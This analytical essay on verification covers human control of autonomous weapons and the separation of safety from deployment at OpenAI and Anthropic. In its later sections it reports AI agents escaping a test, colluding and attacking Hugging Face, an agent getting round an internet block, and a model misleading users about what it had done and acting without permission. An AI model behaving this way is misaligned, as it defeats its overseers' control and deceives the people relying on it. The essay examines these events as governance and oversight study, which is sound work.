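Under New START, the United States and Russia disagreed about whether a weapon that had lost a function could regain it. To meet the treaty's limits, the United States disabled 56 missile tubes on its submarines, converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, and showed Russian inspectors the conversions. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, since American technicians might reverse the work. If they still counted, the United States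 was 97 over the limit of 800. American officials answered that the treaty required them to remove the capability, not to make the removal irreversible.

Russia had an interest in complaining, but the underlying problem was real. The inspectors could see that technicians had removed parts and blocked connections, but they could not tell whether spare parts were stored in a warehouse.

### The same drone in two modes

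A small drone with a camera, a radio, a processor and an explosive charge could have software that outlines a vehicle on a pilot's screen and either waits for the pilot to confirm the attack or attacks without confirmation. Both modes need the same parts, and the difference may be a single instruction that tells the program whether to wait.

The Cold War methods do not work on these drones. A satellite cannot find a functionally related difference, because the forbidden function needs no extra part. Inspectors also have no equivalent of neutrons to measure, since the processor does almost the same work in both modes. An army could change the mode of 10,000 drones with one update and change them back before an inspector arrived, whereas reversing the work on 41 bombers would have taken technicians, hangars and time.

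Weapons with both automatic and manual modes existed before modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which has defended ships against missiles since 1980, can detect, track and fire at a target by itself or wait for its crew before firing. A sailor on a passing ship cannot tell which mode it is in.

Hardware can sometimes rule out either remote human control or autonomous targeting. If a drone has no receiver, nobody can approve its targets after launch. A drone cannot choose a vehicle as a target if its processor is too weak to recognise one. But a receiver shows only that a person could have given an order. Some drones in Ukraine are connected to the operator by a thin optical fibre, which enemies cannot jam. Even the fibre proves only that a person or another computer could send commands from the other end.

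Wreckage does not always reveal whether a human controlled an attack either. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before, and that these were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer said that an operator has to order each attack. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a victim by itself. According to A News, public information does not always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

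Negotiators could still try a rule like the one on radars, which would limit something visible that matters more than the mode. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Small drones with charges too weak to damage a vehicle are mostly useful against people, and an inspector can weigh a charge. But armies also fly such drones by remote control, so a ban would have to cover those too. The radar rule also ruled out some harmless radars, but that was a small sacrifice compared with giving up one of the most widely used weapons in current wars.

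### Sealed records of attacks

A record of the attack might show who made the decision, even if the weapon cannot. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed such records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armed forces would record each attack, including what the operator saw and when the operator gave the order. They would keep the record but seal it with a hash, as a developer might do with its training data. If another country later challenged an attack, the attacker would have to release the record, and anyone could check it against the hash.

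Suppose a drone destroys a lorry at 14:07 on a Tuesday. That evening the attacking army sends an international body one combined hash of the day's records, which doesn't reveal even how many attacks there were. Six months later the other side gives the body the time and place of the strike and demands proof. The army then has to produce a record that fits the crater and matches the hash it sent that evening.

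The proposal has an advantage over the checks on data centres, because the victim of an attack knows that it happened. An army could leave a computing job off a list without anyone noticing, but it would find it harder to deny destroying a lorry. The victim's evidence therefore helps to check whether the records are complete, but only partially, because several forces may be firing at once and some attacks leave no survivors.

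A hash also cannot show that a record was true when the army sealed it. Software could trigger the button on an operator's console and log the press as human, so Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would need trustworthy recording equipment, and perhaps video of the operator. The scheme would work worst where armies most want autonomy, such as when the enemy jams a drone's radio. Nobody can then guide the drone to its target, and the drone cannot send back a record before it blows up.

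Even an honest record does not settle how much a person has to do. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Sealed records could have been used to check the 20-second claim, but not to decide whether 20 seconds is enough.

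An outsider can tell little from the number of strikes about whether humans kept control. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, according to Antena 3, or about one every 86 seconds. Even at that rate, 20 officers working in parallel around the clock would have had nearly half an hour for each target, and officers may have studied many of the targets weeks earlier. An outsider would need the times in the records to know how long officers spent on each target.

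Armed forces would have good reasons to refuse such checks, since a record of an attack may show the enemy how well a camera sees through smoke. A neutral body could protect these secrets by waiting some years and then examining the records privately, but by then it would be too late to act on a breach.

### Inspecting the trigger

Inspectors might also examine the weapon before anyone uses it. Mittelsteadt proposes that they read only the software that fires it, which is possible because engineers build drones from subsystems, such as navigation, sensing and firing. Inspectors could divide these into "verification zones", which they would examine closely, and "quarantine zones", which the host could keep secret. The subsystem that releases the weapon would be in a verification zone. Inspectors would assume that AI controls everything in the quarantine zones.

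The inspectors then trace where the firing subsystem gets its orders. If an order can come from a quarantine zone, they treat the weapon as capable of firing under AI control. If every order comes from a human source through inspected software, the weapon passes. The method protects secrets fairly well, because the code that opens a bomb release is much less sensitive than the code that recognises a tank. Mittelsteadt compares it to letting an inspector read the code for an iPhone's torch app but not its operating system.

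Inspectors could detect later changes by keeping a hash of the approved code and comparing it with a hash of the weapon's code on their next visit. They could also attach a monitor to the weapon to pick up the faint radio signals its processor gives off and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. Mittelsteadt presents these ideas as starting points for engineers and accepts that a determined state could probably deceive inspectors. He thinks the methods would still be useful if a cheating state could not be sure of avoiding detection.

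Inspectors who trace an order back to a person learn who can fire, but software in a quarantine zone may still have chosen the target. The officer who gave the order could be approving a list of targets that nobody has time to read. To confirm that a person sent the order, inspectors would need to examine the console and the network as well as the drone. Each additional system they examine brings them closer to the secrets that the zones were supposed to protect.

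Software updates also make inspection difficult, because armies in a drone war may change their software every few weeks as the enemy changes its jamming. Every update alters the hash, so inspectors would have to return or the approved version would soon be useless. The approach seems better suited to large systems that change slowly and keep the crew and the weapon in one place, such as a ship's missile battery. It offers much less for cheap drones, because an inspected drone may be one of thousands and the army expects to lose it within days.

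### Testing together

Rivals could also test weapons or their safeguards in front of each other. For example, engineers could cut a drone's radio link as it approached a dummy tank and see whether it turned away. Repeated tests would give outsiders some evidence that the safeguard works. Both sides would also have to define "human control", because testers need to know what counts as a failure.

In 1988 the US and the Soviet Union each measured the other's nuclear explosion. The experiment helped to settle an argument because the rock under the test site stayed the same afterwards, whereas a drone's software can change after an inspection. Software can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. Regulators caught the company after researchers measured the cars' emissions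 on ordinary roads. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon would be to measure its behaviour during a war.

Joint testing is therefore better at finding accidents than deceit. Governments have reason to want to find accidents, since none gains from a weapon that attacks when its radio fails. In November 2026 Bessent said he expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping them subject to human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods is easier than testing weapons together, because each side can learn how the other looks for faults without handing over anything to test.

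### Are promises useful if nobody can check them?

War on the Rocks argues that verification is the wrong standard for the US–China dialogue. It treats the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of a war neither wants. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships at sea. In 1987 they added centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, which the United States and Russia extended to cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

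None of these arrangements restricted either side's arsenal, and a government could leave them easily. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks concedes this and adds that talks can become an end in themselves, but argues that communication is usually better than none. If one side departs from the behaviour both expect, the other may also get an early warning.

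That last benefit depends on the other side noticing a breach. When a Soviet captain steered too close to an American destroyer, its crew could see him, and a government could tell whether a hotline call had arrived. These measures had no inspectors because they hardly needed any. If an army removes the approval step from its drones, its rival does not see the change, so a promise of human control lacks the visibility that helped the naval agreement work.

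Critics can argue that a promise to keep humans in control gives false comfort if no one can check it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then expanded its secret weapons programme. The danger is greatest if a government gives something up because it believes the promise. For example, a navy might keep a person in charge of its missile defences, which makes them slower, and rely on its rival to do the same. If the rival has secretly switched to automatic fire, the first navy may not find out until they are in battle, when its own defences are slower.

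A promise to keep humans in control of military AI needs much less verification when each side would mostly want to keep it anyway. In an invented example, a government gains 1 unit of security if both sides keep humans in control, but loses 5 if it does so and its rival cheats. It should keep the promise only if the chance of cheating is below one in six. If human control is also worth 2 units to the government whatever its rival does, because officers catch the software's mistakes, the government gains 3 when the rival complies and loses 3 when the rival cheats. It can then keep the promise as long as the chance of cheating is below one in two.

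The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons probably belongs in that category, because few leaders would want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war. Even so, outsiders may learn the facts very late. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to order a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, after talking to people who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Early Western accounts suggested it might act by itself, but Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on it, said a crew in a bunker had to make the final decision. Satellites could not have shown the Americans that the crew existed or what it was allowed to refuse.

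For weapons on the battlefield, the incentive to cheat is stronger, because a few seconds can decide who survives. The US–China dialogue may do more good on subjects where silence would hurt both sides. Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Either government could also use the incident channel to tell the other that an armed drone had crossed a border after losing its link and that nobody had ordered it to attack. The government receiving that message could not confirm it, but it could ask for the drone's records and watch for more drones, and it would have a reason to wait before firing back.

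## Can outsiders verify that a developer keeps safety separate from deployment?

When an AI developer promises to keep safety separate from deployment, outsiders want to know who decided to release a model and whether that person could have refused, just as they want to know who decided to attack when an army promises human control. The separation is meant to prevent people who gain from a release from being the only judges of its safety. An honest manager whose bonus depends on an October launch may still read an ambiguous test result as good news.

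### What splitting the Atomic Energy Commission changed

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations, and decided whether those stations were safe enough to run. By the early 1970s some of its experts doubted that the emergency systems for cooling an overheated reactor would work, but the division that controlled the money for safety research was mainly interested in developing new reactors. Several of these experts aired their doubts at public hearings that began in 1972.

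Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began licensing civilian reactors, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over weapons and reactor development. The regulators also got their own research office, so they no longer depended on the people promoting reactors to pay for safety tests.

But most of the regulatory staff and rules stayed the same. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, which paid more attention to licensing plants than to overall safety.

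The split did not cover the weapons plants either. The Department of Energy ran them through contractors and judged their safety itself, largely in secret. In 1989 FBI agents searched Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created an outside safety board for the plants in 1988, but it could only make recommendations.

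Supporters of nuclear power have the opposite complaint, that a regulator may ask for more precautions than the risk justifies. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that it would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. A regulator takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit when a power station opens on time. An AI safety committee with no stake in sales could be too cautious for the same reason.

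### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), Altman had dismantled another safety team weeks before. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

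Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could set conditions on its 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider society as well as its shareholders. The Fletcher School notes that the board of such a business normally decides for itself how to weigh those interests. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's company board may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity.

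The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI also protects the safety committee, which belongs to the foundation. A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. The committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings. The foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's powers. Delaware set similar conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, had to be outside the company's board within a year.

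Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares and can choose a majority of the company's directors. The Trust influences releases through these directors, who can replace the chief executive, but it does not approve releases itself. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace of development. That may be true, but a pledge to pause is mostly useful when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Outsiders can see from the published policy that the pledge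 is gone, but not whether any director chosen by the Trust argued for keeping it.

### Formal and working independence

A safety committee has formal independence if its charter and reporting line put it outside the control of the people who want to release a model. It has working independence if it gets the information it needs, has its own staff and budget, and can stop a release in practice. Outsiders can usually check formal independence from published documents. Working independence is harder to check because the evidence is what people did, often in private.

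Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, has gone through the conditions one by one. Its findings show how much less outsiders know about working independence:

| What independence requires | Formal evidence at OpenAI | Evidence of how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **A separate reporting line** | The committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair is not a company director | Most foundation directors are also company directors |
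| **Information** | The chair receives what the company board receives | Nobody outside knows when the committee learned of recent security incidents |
| **Staff and budget** | The company must provide the foundation with reasonable resources free of charge | No public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| **Power to stop a release** | The committee can halt any release | The chair has testified to two formal requests for delay |

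The evidence about delays comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more data. This is good evidence because he gave it under oath and said who had acted. He also said that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or it may have only asked for delays they could easily accept. To tell which, outsiders would need to know which models it delayed, for how long and why.

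The lack of staff may matter more than the overlapping boards. Committee members work part-time and depend on what employees choose to show them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark does not prove that the foundation neglects oversight. But it is consistent with a committee that reviews other people's safety work and has few means of checking it.

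In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and the committee. The OpenAI Foundation says he attends company board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment met the condition for a second director outside the company board about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, counts two such directors out of 11. The foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and it is very unlikely to have chosen him if it only wanted agreement. On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior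 and results", which his appointment cannot provide.

Many safety decisions also have to be made too quickly for a board committee to make them. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Employees on duty must make such decisions, so the separation also depends on whether a junior engineer can stop an expensive training run without asking the person responsible for finishing it.

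### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

A company can easily adopt a charter, so giving up a valuable release should be stronger evidence that it keeps safety separate from deployment. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, the model had been more likely than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mislead users about what it had done. It also started work without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

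The decision was more costly because OpenAI's annual conference for software developers began the next day. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* notes that OpenAI has used this event to present new models to customers it competes for with Anthropic, and that large developers rarely abandon a release over safety. GPT-6.1 Astra's better results in writing and in finishing long tasks would have helped it sell.

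But OpenAI lost less than the headlines suggested, because it had postponed some of its return on GPT-6.1 Astra without writing off the whole investment. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before, and said more would follow soon. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) says it also expected to train later models from the same base.

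OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to release the model, since businesses do not want software that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. The company was under political pressure too. In July its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the White House was about to receive the heads of the leading AI companies. A developer with no independent safety function might have made the same decision.

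A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a company with a truly independent committee would shelve such a model 80 per cent of the time, and a company without one would do so 50 per cent of the time because of its customers and the press. An observer who thought the two kinds of company equally likely, and then saw the model shelved, should put the chance that the committee is independent at 62 per cent. If customers would have loved the model and it endangered only other people, the figures might instead be 60 per cent and 10 per cent, and the same observer should put the chance at 86 per cent.

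The shelving therefore supports the claim that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release when tests go badly. It is much weaker evidence on whether safety staff can overrule the people who want to deploy. Jain explained what was wrong with the model, but the public accounts do not identify who made the decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Drawing on TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) says in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the safety committee makes the final decision on releases.

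At least three accounts fit these facts. The committee may have refused permission, the safety team may have persuaded Altman, or Altman may have decided for business reasons and asked the safety team to explain the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, does not indicate which is correct. It says that "we" are holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, that the advisory group "may" review such judgements, and that the committee may oversee them.

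OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a short record of each major release decision, with the date the committee received the evidence, what managers recommended and what the committee decided. It has good reasons not to publish full minutes, because reviewers might stop writing frankly if they expected to be quoted in a lawsuit, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. A short record would avoid most of that harm. The California attorney general, whose office may meet senior company staff every quarter, could ask to compare the record with the minutes.

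### Evaluators inside the company

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigate how its agents had behaved. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The investigation shows that outsiders with access can find out a good deal in a few weeks, even about a failure that is very embarrassing for the company.

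The investigation was about the agents, but whether safety was kept separate from deployment depends on the managers. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. In September, the campaign still did not know whether the safety committee had heard about any of this before the attack. Because all of this happened before a release, a committee that reviewed only finished models would have been too late to intervene.

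On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest current training run of one type, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

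Zvi Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether its models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request cuts because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo can say how any cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

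Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is especially important for a separation pledge because it excludes the kind of evidence that would best show pressure on a safety reviewer. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a manager relaxed a test because the launch date was close. If the manager left nothing in writing and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The restriction also protects OpenAI from gossip, and it protects engineers who speak carelessly.

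By December 2026 the evaluators had agreements and access, but Apollo's four-month period had not ended. The evaluators' assignments mostly concern models and safeguards, and none of the published ones covers who can overrule whom.

### Whistleblowers, lawsuits and auditors

Defectors provided the best evidence about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Similarly, an insider at an AI developer may be the only person who can say why a safety reviewer changed a recommendation. A California law, SB 53, has protected some insiders since January 2026. It bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to tell anyone who uses it what is being done about their report.

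SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A sales assistant who overhears a manager pressing a safety reviewer has to rely on older, more general laws, and the pressure itself may not be illegal. SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, so a clear written rule, such as one forbidding managers to edit a safety report, could make such interference a violation. But companies write their own frameworks. According to Not For Private Gain, the one OpenAI published for this purpose in May 2026 is weaker than its Preparedness Framework. It mostly covers models released outside the company and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice.

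California's whistleblower protection was in force throughout 2026, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well it works. The state's attorney general must start publishing anonymised information about whistleblower reports in 2027. A low number of reports could mean either that companies behave well or that their staff are afraid to report problems.

Courts can demand documents that no company would volunteer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The state still has to prove these allegations. If the case goes ahead, emails and testimony could show what the safety committee knew and when. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, is also investigating several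 developers. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Both methods are slow, expensive for the company, and likely to begin only after something has gone wrong.

Audits could provide the same kind of evidence more regularly, though Illinois will not require them until 2028. An auditor could choose past release decisions at random and ask for the paperwork. If a company made 40 such decisions in a year and managers overruled the safety staff in four, an auditor who examined ten would have a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. But the auditor would find nothing if managers had pressured the safety staff into recommending release.

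The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by six technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, also calls for outside audits. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, outside auditors to check both, and an independent committee of directors to make sure that managers fix any problems. This describes a separation of safety from deployment fairly well, but in little detail. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord fits on one page. It is voluntary, and Baker Botts finds no formal way to enforce it, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises may still come to influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

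Auditors also need to be checked, but the AI accord has no body to inspect them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will do this and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. She runs a company that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring her business, but accounting has had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and created a board to inspect audit firms.

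OpenAI presents its four embedded evaluators as part of carrying out the accord. This is a real step, but they assess selected questions under agreements with the company, which falls short of a full audit of its controls. Stronger checks would also place a burden on OpenAI that its rivals might not share. In an essay published at the end of November, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises, the company said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. It said its pause in training that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

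### Governments that test AI and want to use it

Governments could check developers from outside, but their own AI safety bodies also mix safety with other functions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, and it works with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Its tasks include resisting foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. In 2025 it published an unfavourable assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The findings may well have been right, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether CAISI was acting as a safety tester or a competitor.

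Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it more work on crime and national security. The institute works with defence and intelligence specialists. Its parent department also wants to attract AI companies and has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Publishing a result that embarrasses a partner is some evidence that the institute works independently, though outsiders cannot know which results it kept secret.

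China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, brings together universities and state research institutes. One of them belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also supervises the defence industry. Software testing has closer links to intelligence. American researchers say the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, runs a national centre that examines software for security flaws. They suspect that its spies get to use some of these flaws before anyone fixes them.

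There is a good argument for combining these roles. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require classified information about how such weapons work, and security agencies employ many of the people who understand it. Excluding those people from safety testing could make the tests worse.

Safety and intelligence goals can conflict when a test finds a capability that would be useful in an attack. Suppose a government tester discovers that a new model can break into a common type of internet router. The safety response is to tell the developer to restrict the model and the manufacturer to repair the router. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep the method secret and use it against a foreign government. Britain and the United States have published general procedures for deciding when to disclose software flaws, but they usually keep individual decisions secret.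 Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret.

The shortage of experts makes clean separation difficult even when everyone wants it. Before Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and then head of AI safety at the US institute that became CAISI. He still advises CAISI but takes no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluation. Outsiders can check that he has promised to recuse himself, but his recusal leaves CAISI to test models without one of the people best qualified to do it.
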